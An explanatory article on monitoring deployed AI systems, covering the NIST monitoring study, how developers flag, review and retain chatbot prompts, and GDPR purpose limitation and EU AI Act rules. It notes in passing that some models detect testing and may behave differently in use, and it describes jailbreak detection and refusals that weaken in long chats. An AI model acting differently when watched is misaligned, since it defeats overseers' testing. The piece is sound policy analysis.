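# Purpose limitation and disclosure in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

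## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what it does once people are using it. The system might be a chatbot, a coding assistant or a model inside a hospital's booking software, and monitoring ranges from counting server failures to having an employee read a customer's conversation. Two kinds of organisation do it. A *developer* (European Union law says "provider") builds an AI model or system and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. A *deployer* uses the system in its own work or product, as the hospital does. Either might hold records of what people typed, and disputes over monitoring are mostly about what they may do with those records.

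*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as NIST AI 800-4, explains why the tests developers run before release are not enough. These tests mostly happen in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything real users will try. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

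### Six purposes, and the records each one needs

Rao and colleagues define monitoring very broadly, as any type of measurement of a system in at least partial working operation. It may be continuous or occasional. They leave out measurements of the wider world, such as how many firms have adopted AI, and sort the rest into six categories. A hospital with a booking chatbot could plausibly do all six:

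| Category | What it checks | What the hospital might do | What it would have to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Compare the appointments the chatbot books with what patients asked for | A sample of conversations, with the right answer for each |
| Operational | Whether the service stays up | Measure response times and outages | Timings and error logs, with no conversation text |
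| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Find out whether older patients give up halfway | Conversations, plus something about who the patients are |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Spot an account that keeps trying to extract other patients' details | Prompts over weeks, tied to an account |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and policies | Check that the chatbot never gives medical advice, if the hospital forbids it | Outputs, and the rules in force at the time |
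| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | See whether one group of patients ends up waiting longer | Outcomes for many patients over a long period |

These purposes require very different amounts of information about people. Operational monitoring often doesn't require the text of conversations. Security monitoring usually does, and it also requires linking prompts sent from the same account on different days. Rao and colleagues intended the categories to be largely separate but acknowledged some overlap. The records overlap much more than the purposes do. A log that the hospital keeps to catch attackers could also be used to study how older patients use the chatbot, or to check whether a particular patient has mentioned drinking.

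Monitoring almost always involves data about people, even when nobody set out to study them. The privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual (OECD, 2013). A prompt with an account number attached meets that definition. People also tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their relatives, so the data can include people who never opened an account.

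Removing names only partly protects privacy. Rao and colleagues review an analysis of real chatbot conversations in which Mireshghallah and others found that automatic detectors of identifying information mostly miss the sensitive material in sexually explicit storytelling. They also review work by Chan and others, who point out that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help an outsider work out who was using it. The NIST study accordingly lists privacy among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop attendee said it was difficult to keep the system transparent while staying out of users' private affairs.

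The study is a good guide to practitioners' concerns, but it doesn't try to measure whether any kind of monitoring works. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts, and a larger one with breakout groups. Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250 participants, but the attendance figures they list (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion, while human factors took up a smaller share, which suggests that people who run these systems have questions that researchers have not yet fully addressed.

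The study leaves open the questions "why monitor?" and "who monitors?" Attendees raised practical questions, such as how monitoring fits into the rest of risk management and how it differs from an audit. One asked how to make the outputs of monitoring more broadly useful, for example in reporting incidents. That is a sensible engineering goal, but users whose conversations are among those outputs have reason to ask what the broader uses would include.

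### From a prompt to a closed account

Someone is most likely to read a user's words during security and compliance monitoring. Developers carry out the steps of this monitoring in much the same order. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service, describes the steps in some detail.

Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text or images into categories, check both the user's prompt and the model's answer for harmful content and rate its severity. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists other tools the company uses on its services, including blocklists, reports from other users and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

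Next, a second layer of software looks for patterns. Microsoft's version weighs how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules ("jailbreaks") count as a sign of intent. A crime novelist's single murder scene should therefore score low, while repeated rewordings of a refused request should score high. A high enough score produces a *flag*, an automated mark on an interaction or account that seems to need attention. Because the score depends on patterns across messages, the system has to keep some record of the customer's past activity.

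By default, Microsoft has another AI model, rather than a person, check a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft does not store what that model reads. An employee steps in when the automated check is unavailable or not confident enough. These reviewers may see only material that has already been flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern. They must look up individual requests on secured workstations, with a team manager's prior approval, and reviewers for services based in the European Economic Area work there too. These rules restrict who can read the material, but they do not determine what the company may do with what the reviewers find.

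If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension or termination. At consumer scale, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That total covers more than misuse of Claude, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for signing up from a country it does not serve. Banned users can appeal.

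Monitoring also involves keeping records. When businesses use OpenAI's models through the API, which connects their own software to the models, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. OpenAI can keep them longer where the law requires it, or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

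Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when a consumer deletes a conversation, the company removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. If Anthropic's automated systems have flagged the conversation as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It applies the same periods to flagged chats in its business products. For up to five years after deleting the text, Anthropic may therefore hold a score that marks someone as a rule-breaker without the conversation that could show whether the score was right.

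Some business customers avoid most of this storage through *zero data retention* (ZDR), an arrangement in which the developer does not store a customer's prompts or outputs after processing a request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI, for example, keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It also keeps administrative logs, which cover events such as changes to a customer's users and settings rather than the content of conversations.

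### What the developer sees and what the deployer sees

The developer and the deployer see different things in the same traffic. A developer can compare activity across many customers but may not know who is typing. To Microsoft, the hospital is a customer account with its own separate store of flagged text. Microsoft takes the developer's role here because it hosts the models and runs the monitoring itself, and the prompts do not go to OpenAI, which built the models.

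The hospital sees only its own traffic, but it can link that traffic to individual staff. Microsoft offers deployers a report that lists potentially abusive users. The analysis relies on user information that the deployer sends with each request, so a deployer that sends staff identifiers can match an entry on the list to an employee. Microsoft's reviewers may know only that someone at the hospital keeps making worrying requests.

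The developer and the employer also set retention periods separately. OpenAI offers compliance logs to enterprise customers and keeps them for 30 days. It advises customers who want the logs for longer to download them continuously and store them under their own policies. An employee who has read that the developer deletes logs after a month therefore still does not know how long the employer keeps its copy.

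Developers and deployers also each have gaps in what they can see. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who found that developers do not know how their models are being used unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. Deployers cannot see the work questions that staff put to a chatbot through personal accounts. A developer still receives those conversations and handles them under its consumer terms. OpenAI makes customers who choose ZDR responsible for ensuring that their own users keep to its policies, so less storage by the developer may well mean more monitoring by the deployer.

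### Three commitments and where they come from

An organisation that monitors a deployed AI system could make three commitments. It could state the purpose of the monitoring specifically enough for an outsider to tell when the organisation had gone beyond it. It could name a *responsible officer*, who answers for how the monitoring is done and for keeping it to that purpose. And it could publish a *monitoring notice* saying what it monitors and why, who does the monitoring, how long the records last and what can happen to a user as a result. There was some demand for this kind of clarity at the NIST workshops, where one attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Klyman found little public information about how developers respond when users break their policies.

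*Purpose limitation* is the rule that data collected for a stated purpose may not be used for another that is incompatible with it. The rule comes from the fair information principles of the 1970s, particularly a 1973 report to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* held that people must be able to prevent any new use of their data without their consent. The OECD wrote a looser version into its 1980 privacy guidelines, under which an organisation must specify its purposes no later than when it collects the data and may add others that are "not incompatible" with them. European lawmakers later developed that phrase into the compatibility test of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

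Suppose an AI developer stores prompts to catch misuse and later wants to study loneliness among its users. It would have to ask for their consent under the 1973 rule, but under the 1980 rule it could argue that the second purpose is close enough to the first.

The other two commitments are just as old. HEW wanted every organisation with an automated system of personal records to identify "one person immediately responsible" for it and to publish a yearly notice giving the system's purposes, the types of use, how long the data would be kept, and the responsible person's name and address. The notice was also supposed to list the categories of data in the system. A benefits office can do this easily because it designs its own forms, but nobody can list in advance what a chatbot's users will type.

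In 2026 these questions became a commercial dispute. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required businesses that wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' data retention, while OpenAI previewed a way to monitor without it. There are roughly three positions on what monitoring should be allowed to do. The first is that a narrow purpose should be fixed in advance and the organisation held to it. The second is that developers should monitor broadly and reuse what they learn wherever it makes AI safer. Supporters of the third expect less from rules about purpose and would rather build systems in which the developer's staff cannot read the data at all.

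## The case for a narrow purpose fixed in advance

The people who want to limit monitoring to a narrow purpose are mostly data protection authorities, privacy scholars and civil liberties groups. They don't generally object to a developer looking for fraudsters, but they worry about the prompts that stay on the company's servers afterwards and about who decides what happens to those prompts.

### Power, consent and speech

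Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that whoever holds a large body of data, or a model trained on it, has power over other people even before using it. They imagine a hospital research group that trains a model to predict depression from recordings of patients' voices. An insurance company that obtained the model could run it on anyone who called its hotline, including people with no connection to the hospital. They think rights that people can use only after a particular misuse are too weak, because such misuse is hard to prove, often does little damage in any single case and rarely reaches a court.

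A company that stores chatbot prompts has the same kind of power. Someone there could search a month of prompts for users who are pregnant, looking for another job or talking to a journalist. Even if nobody ever runs that search, users still depend on the company choosing not to run it.

Users' agreement to the terms, the usual defence of monitoring, means little if the company can change what that agreement covers. A user who accepts scanning for fraud has not agreed to scanning for anything else. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier distrust consent even when an organisation asks for it, because people applying for a job or an insurance policy may have to accept a predictive model's assessment or see their application go nowhere. This is awkward for European law, because an organisation that obtains fresh consent does not have to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

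The argument about speech predates chatbots. In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stopped parts of a national census. It reasoned that people will try not to stand out if they can't tell whether someone is recording unusual behaviour and might later use or share the record. They might stay away from a political meeting, for example, so the court saw a danger to democracy as well as to the individual.

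There is some evidence for this effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the press reported on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. But that case involved a government, and the surveillance had just been widely reported. A chatbot user who has never looked at a retention policy has no reason to be nervous, and people do seem to tell chatbots a great deal. The effect probably depends on people being surprised by how their data is used. Someone who learns that a prompt about their drinking ended up somewhere unexpected will type less next time, and such surprises are rarer when the company keeps to a fixed purpose.

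### The two halves of the rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR turns these arguments into a two-part rule. The first part says that an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes".

The second half bans incompatible uses but allows compatible ones. Article 6(4) lists five factors for telling them apart, without giving them weights, and an organisation may consider others too. The organisation does not need to make this assessment if the person has consented to the new use, or if certain EU or national laws provide for it.

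| Factor in Article 6(4) | What it means for chatbot prompts kept to detect misuse |
|---|---|
| Any link between the old purpose and the new one | Strong if the new use is also about misuse, weak if it is about sales |
| The context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation | Users came for help with a task. They might expect checks for abuse, but not much else |
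| The nature of the data, especially sensitive data such as health, religion or criminal offences | Counts against every new use, because people type all of these things into chatbots |
| Possible consequences for the people concerned | Anything from nothing at all to a closed account, or a model that repeats their words to a stranger |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) | Help most when the new use doesn't depend on knowing who typed what |

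### Four new uses for one month of prompts

Suppose a developer keeps every prompt to its consumer chatbot for 30 days with the account number attached. It has told users that it does this to detect attempts to get help with fraud, hacking or violence. Then four teams inside the company ask for the data.

The security team wants to find a type of attack that nobody had seen when the developer wrote its notice, such as splitting a request for malware into forty harmless-looking pieces. This passes easily. The purpose is arguably the same, because hacking was already on the list and only the technique is new. Even if the purpose counts as new, it is closely linked to the original one and users could reasonably expect it. The team can also cite the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Its December 2024 opinion on AI models gives improving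 threat detection in an information system as an example of an interest that may be legitimate. The team might still have trouble with the 30-day limit. To keep examples for longer, it needs a reason to keep those particular prompts, and that reason won't justify keeping the rest of the month's prompts.

The model team wants to train on the prompts, and whether it should depends on the model. Training a classifier to recognise fraud from flagged prompts is close to the original purpose, and the team can remove the account numbers first. Training the next version of the chatbot has much less to do with misuse. That chatbot might repeat private details to a stranger, and the developer can't easily remove a prompt from a trained model when the 30 days are up.

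The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies the UK GDPR, requires developers who reuse personal data for training to consider whether training is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. This leaves room for some reuse, but how much is disputed. In the ICO's consultation, developers asked for a broad interpretation to support innovation, while many respondents from the creative industries said that people do not expect companies to take their information for training. The developer in this example, whose notice mentions only misuse, would probably fail the compatibility test if it trained its general chatbot on the data, and would do better to ask users first.

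Suppose an economist on the staff wants to know which occupations use the chatbot and for what. Article 5(1)(b) treats research as "not incompatible" with the original purpose if the organisation applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as using no more personal data than necessary. The economist can probably meet these safeguards by working with coded accounts and publishing only totals. The dispute is over whether a company's study of its own customers is scientific research. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. A published study with a proper method has a good claim to be research, but a private study of which professions would pay a higher subscription does not, even if the same economist runs it on the same data.

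The advertising team's use of the data fails on almost every factor. Selling running shoes is unrelated to catching fraudsters, and users did not type in their symptoms to receive offers. Safeguards hardly help, because targeted advertising depends on linking what someone typed to them. The developer would need fresh consent.

Whichever of the four teams uses the prompts, the organisation also needs a separate exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. A use can therefore be compatible with the original purpose and still be unlawful for prompts that contain such data.

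The developer would carry out this assessment itself, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard as a major weakness of Article 6(4). They also call its criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". Their criticism is reasonable, because the five factors don't specify how much a weak link between purposes matters when the safeguards are good, and the team that wants the data may well help to write the assessment. The test works best on extreme cases. It would reject the advertising team's request and allow the security team's, but a company could argue the model team's request either way until a regulator reviewed it.

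### The Digital Omnibus has not changed the rule yet

The economist's position could soon become easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) compares the current wording of Article 5(1)(b) with the Commission's version, which would treat further processing for research as compatible regardless of the conditions in Article 6(4). The company would still need the Article 89 safeguards, and its work would still have to qualify as research.

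This is only a proposal. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has also adopted a position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), and Parliament had not done so by 24 November. The EU adopted the AI part of the wider package in June, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports, but it has not yet adopted the part containing the GDPR amendments. In December 2026 a developer therefore still has to apply Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) as they have stood since the GDPR took effect in 2018.

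Regulators and civil liberties groups disagree about the research amendment. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Regulators Issue Opinion on Revisions of GDPR and Other Data Laws*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the clarification but wanted clearer rules on whether a compatible second use needs a new legal basis. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the amendment weakens purpose limitation and that a wide definition of research would let companies present AI development and optimisation as science.

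Whether EDRi is right depends mostly on that definition. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), said researchers should work autonomously and independently and add to society's general knowledge. It also let private companies qualify, accepted commercial aims, and left each organisation to assess and justify its own claim to be doing research. An AI developer's economics team could plausibly meet that standard. Ordinary product development fits less well, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* takes the two regulators to mean that product research and development does not necessarily count.

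Another amendment has caused more alarm. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and AI companies often rely on "legitimate interest". This ground requires the organisation to identify a real interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that people's rights do not override it. The Council's Article 88 bis would provide that developing and operating AI can be such an interest. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), one Council presidency reduced the clause to a recital, which is explanatory text without the force of an article, and the next restored it in September. The word "operating" matters for monitoring because it would cover the prompts people type into a working system, including anything they type about others.

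noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, argues that companies could use decades of personal data with almost no limits. European Law Blog's reading is more cautious and more convincing. The three-part test would formally remain, but lawmakers would have settled part of it in advance for a whole family of technologies, which could influence how organisations and regulators judge the rest. Neither objection is directly about compatibility. The clause concerns the legal ground for processing, so a developer that collected prompts to detect misuse and now wanted to train a chatbot on them would still have to get past Article 6(4).

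### How specific a purpose has to be

A developer could avoid the compatibility test by listing all four teams' uses on the first day, since none of them would then be a second purpose. It would still need a legal ground for each use, and the purposes would have to be specified and explicit, as the first half of Article 5(1)(b) requires.

In 2013 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, gave examples of purposes that are usually too vague unless the organisation adds detail, including improving users' experience, IT security and future research. "Improving our services" is nearly the same as the first of these, and "safety" is broader than the second. A developer could use "safety" to cover blocking a phishing attempt, teaching the next model to refuse, studying lonely users or reporting someone to the police, so a user who read the word would learn very little about what would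 happen to what they wrote.

A vague purpose also makes the GDPR's other tests hard to apply. As European Law Blog explains for legitimate interest, nobody can check whether processing is necessary for an interest stated in broad or shifting terms. For example, a developer may want to keep prompts for 30 days instead of three. If the aim is to catch accounts that spread an attack over several weeks, the developer can support its case with evidence about how long such attacks last. If the aim is "safety", almost any period could be justified, because there will always be some danger that more data might have revealed.

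The ICO applies the same thinking to generative AI. It treats training a model and deploying it as different purposes, and likewise building a model and building an application on top of it. The organisation must state each purpose explicitly and specifically. Twelve of the 16 survey respondents agreed with the ICO's overall analysis, although it received another 30 responses by email and the creative industries were the largest group. Technology trade bodies replied that development and deployment run in a cycle, for example when a model keeps learning from use, so a rigid line between them could stifle innovation. Developers do work this way, which is why the line matters for monitoring. In a continuous cycle, a prompt kept to detect fraud can become training data without anyone noticing that they have decided to reuse it.

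However, the guidance leaves companies with a better idea of what regulators will reject than of what they will accept. Respondents of all kinds asked the ICO for examples of a purpose detailed enough for training, but it promised only to consider the request.

An adequate statement for misuse monitoring doesn't seem very hard to write. The developer could state that it keeps prompts for 30 days to detect attempts to get help with fraud, hacking or violence, that software scans all of them and staff read the ones it flags, and that it does not use them for training or advertising. An outsider could tell if the company broke these commitments. Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for business customers would be a modest demand under such a statement, but a stated purpose of "safety" could cover nearly any use of the data.

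### Whether the limit should follow the data into a model

The purpose attached to a prompt can disappear when someone trains a model on that prompt. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict who may have it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap by applying purpose limitation to models. Under their rule, an organisation could train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes the training data were collected for. Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset would also have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data had since been anonymised. They point to UK Biobank, a large store of health data from British volunteers, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

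Their examples are medical, but a misuse classifier is a good test of the idea. Suppose a developer trains one on flagged conversations, and it learns to recognise users who are planning violence or are in severe distress. The developer could run it on new conversations to detect the same things, or give it to a smaller company for the same job, since the rule restricts how the model is used, not who owns it. The developer could not sell it to an insurer, or to an employer that wanted to find unstable staff.

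That last restriction is the useful one. Under current law, an employer would need a legal ground to run the classifier on a named person, because doing so would be processing personal data. But the sale of the classifier might fall entirely outside the GDPR. The employer would then have the tool before any employee could object, and an employee would have to find out about it and challenge the employer they depend on for their salary.

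The gap may be smaller than it was when Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier released their preprint in January 2024. That December, the EDPB said in an opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should check case by case. A classifier might therefore still fall under the GDPR if someone could extract pieces of the original conversations from it. One that held only general patterns probably would not, and it could be just as useful to the insurer.

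Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's formal definition allows a model to serve only the purposes for which the data were collected, but elsewhere they use the looser phrase "compatible purposes". The difference matters if the developer wants to adapt a fraud classifier to catch adults who groom children. The strict version could force the developer to collect new conversations, and it is hard to see whom that would protect. The looser version would allow the change but would also bring back the self-assessment they criticise in Article 6(4).

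The other problem is with general-purpose models. The rule seems ready to use for classifiers, but much less so for chatbots. A classifier does one thing, so it makes sense to ask whether someone is using it for its purpose. Suppose the developer uses the same flagged conversations to train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. People also use that chatbot to write wedding speeches and debug spreadsheets, which have nothing to do with detecting misuse, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid this training. To permit it, a regulator would have to treat the refusals as a separate function with its own purpose, and it's not obvious how anyone would check that the conversations had influenced nothing else in the model.

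### Risks that nobody has named yet

Developers and some law firms told the ICO that generative AI has too many possible uses for a company to be explicit about its purposes during development. Monitoring poses a similar difficulty, because part of its purpose is to find problems that the developer doesn't yet know about and so can't list in advance.

The developer can avoid much of the difficulty if it describes its purposes by type of harm. Attackers keep inventing new techniques, but they mostly use them to steal money, break into computers or hurt people. A purpose that names those harms also covers techniques the developer did not predict, just as it covered the security team's request.

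Sometimes the harm itself is new. A company that had listed fraud, hacking and violence might come to suspect that some users were growing dependent on its chatbot for companionship, which isn't ordinary misuse. It could then amend its purposes openly, with a date and a reason, and apply the new purpose to prompts it received from then on. For older prompts, it would go through the Article 6(4) factors. If it keeps prompts for 30 days, it would lose at most a month of history by leaving the older ones alone. That loss is minor in most cases, but it could be serious if the harm is severe and the evidence is in that month's prompts.

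A weakness of open amendment is that a company could amend its purposes every few weeks until they covered everything. Users could at least see this happening, and each new purpose would still have to be specific.

A list of harms does not cover a search that starts with no particular harm in mind, where an analyst groups thousands of conversations by topic and looks for anything odd. The developer could name the search itself as a purpose and limit it in other ways, for instance by using a small random sample, removing the account numbers and promising to take no action against anyone in the sample. It is uncertain whether a regulator would find that specific enough, given what the Working Party thought of "future research". A small sample will also tend to miss rare harms, which are some of the ones developers most want to find.

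## The case for broad monitoring and wider reuse of its findings

Some AI governance researchers and some safety staff at AI companies worry more about how little anyone knows about AI in use. They want developers to collect more information, share more of it and follow up whatever it reveals, though most of them don't want to read strangers' conversations. They object to fixing the purpose of monitoring in advance because that limits the search to dangers somebody has already thought of.

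### Dangers that appear only in use

Rao and colleagues explained why controlled tests miss things. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds that a system can behave differently once someone connects it to a web browser or another tool. Developers also can't foresee everything that might happen when two AI systems interact. A model's score on high-school exam questions doesn't help much in predicting either.

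People's behaviour is just as hard to predict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The review left out monitoring to keep its scope manageable, so it supports more monitoring only indirectly. But these findings are a problem for anyone who wants developers to name in advance the harms they are looking for, because a developer that has never thought hard about possible misuses will leave some of them out of its list of purposes.

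Some harms are also invisible in any single record. Suppose ten employers use the same model to screen job applications, and it marks down people with certain names. An applicant with such a name gets ten rejections, but each employer sees only its own. Only someone who knows that all ten employers use the same model has a reason to look for a common cause. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives CV screening as an example of what monitoring of use could find.

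Monitoring for one danger can uncover another. An analyst investigating a romance scam might notice that the chatbot refused to write the scammer's messages at first but complied after forty exchanges. The same weakness could endanger a teenager who keeps asking the chatbot how to hurt themselves. If the fraud team kept its findings to itself, the developer would leave in place a fault that its own staff had discovered.

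This is probably the best argument for reuse, but it supports reusing findings more than reusing records. The finding that refusals weaken in long conversations is about the chatbot and contains no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't stop the analyst from sharing it with the whole company. The safety team could reproduce the failure with conversations it wrote itself. It would need users' conversations only to learn how often the safeguard had failed and whom that had harmed. Searching those conversations for more scammers is close to the original purpose, while searching for teenagers in distress is further from it and involves health data.

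### Three kinds of information

Stein and Dunlop sort the information they want into three kinds. Stein and colleagues later suggested specific figures that governments could request, and described the drawbacks of each.

| Kind of information | Example | Who usually has it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | How much each industry uses a model | The company that hosts the model | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
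| Application use | What people use a product for, or anonymised chat logs from users who consent | The company that makes the product | Chat logs raise serious privacy concerns, and people who know they are sharing them are not a typical sample |
| Impacts and incidents | Reports of harm, numbers of refused requests and closed accounts | Often people outside the company | Companies that must report misuse have a reason to detect less of it |

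Most of this monitoring is much less intrusive than it sounds. A developer can count requests by industry without keeping anyone's words. Sharing such totals has a precedent in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes it for economic research. Chat logs are the sensitive part, and Stein and colleagues describe the policy involving them as the most privacy-sensitive one they discuss.

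They call monitoring "interconnected" when it links these kinds of information to each other and then to a remedy. Twenty reports of a chatbot giving dangerous advice about medicines would be alarming if a thousand people had asked it about medicines, and less so if ten million had. The incident reports don't include the number of people who asked, which has to come from usage data. A regulator with both could decide whether the developer needs a new safeguard or the product needs to come off the market.

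Much of this information already exists inside companies. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya looked at how far developers share it. They work at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. They recommend four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They found that developers collect some information on all four but generally don't share it, even as totals.

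They blame this partly on developers and deployers seeing different data. An app's maker could give the developer the data it lacks, but the maker has made privacy promises to its users and doesn't want to help its competitors. Researchers and regulators may see neither company's data. Nobody has settled who should report what, so each organisation can say that another is responsible. Developers may also fear lawsuits, and a developer that releases a model for anyone to download can end up with no information about how it is used.

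Pratt and Tanjaya want companies to start by publishing the totals they already have. They also called on governments to produce plans for monitoring incidents by March 2026 and to extend this to usage of the most capable models by March 2027.

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress among 13 organisations. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But it still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are, although learning about harm was the main reason for wanting usage statistics. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but not how often other kinds of misuse occur.

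The report also concludes that developers who host their own services can track how and why people use those services without compromising privacy. If that is right, developers could do a good deal of broad monitoring without much conflict with users' interests.

### What EU law already requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to run a "post-market monitoring system" that actively collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of the data may come from deployers. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must set out its monitoring in a plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk.

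Article 72 specifies the purpose of collecting the data, which is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so a provider can't cite Article 72 as general permission to collect any data that might be useful.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, loosened the rules on the plan. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

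It is harder to tell when Article 72 takes practical effect. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The European Union's Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 itself, but it did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements those systems must meet. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

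Article 72 is formally in force, but until December 2027 providers have almost nothing to check their systems against. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Most chatbots are not high-risk systems in this sense. The models behind the best-known ones fall under separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect society at large. To show that they comply, developers of these models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. Signatories agree to monitor a model after release, including in their own products built on it, to judge whether its systemic risks are still acceptable.

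The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults), watching public forums for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. These are examples, so a developer couldn't cite the Code as requiring it to keep every customer's readable prompts for 30 days.

The Code contains one clear purpose limit. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to their models, and may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. The Code has no matching restriction for ordinary users' prompts.

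The amended Act gives providers another reason to monitor. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The recitals list abuse detection as a possible safeguard. For providers that control their system through a website, the recitals also list methods of tracking and reporting misuse, "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". A provider that never looked for this kind of misuse might therefore find it hard to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

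Lawmakers were stricter with the regulator. Information that the EU's AI Office collects under its new enforcement powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". The Act is broad, so this limit isn't especially narrow, but it does stop the office from giving a company's records to the tax authorities, for example.

### Keeping little data and still tracing an incident

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, try to specify what good monitoring of incidents would involve. They propose five principles:

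- *Continuous*: monitoring lasts from release until the system is switched off, and the developer sets a target for how quickly it should notice a problem.
- *Calibrated*: the developer balances false alarms against missed incidents, and checks the balance again after every major change.
- *Traceable*: the records are good enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened.
- *Impact-inclusive*: once the developer detects an incident, it records how many people were affected, how badly and for how long.
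- *Privacy-preserving by default*: the developer obtains informed consent or disguises identities, and collects as little sensitive data as possible.

The third and fifth principles conflict. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a heart medicine and the patient collapses six weeks later. To find the cause, an investigator would want the whole conversation, the model version, its settings and any recent change to its safety filters. If the developer deleted prompts after a week, the investigator would have the settings but not the conversation. If it kept only totals, the investigator would have only aggregate figures, such as a 4% rise in medical questions that month.

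Pseudonyms give patients some privacy. An investigator can follow a conversation under a code name, but the hospital needs real names to compare the chat with the patient's medical record and to warn others who got the same advice. Whoever holds the list linking codes to names can identify everyone on it, and even without that list, removing names only partly protects people.

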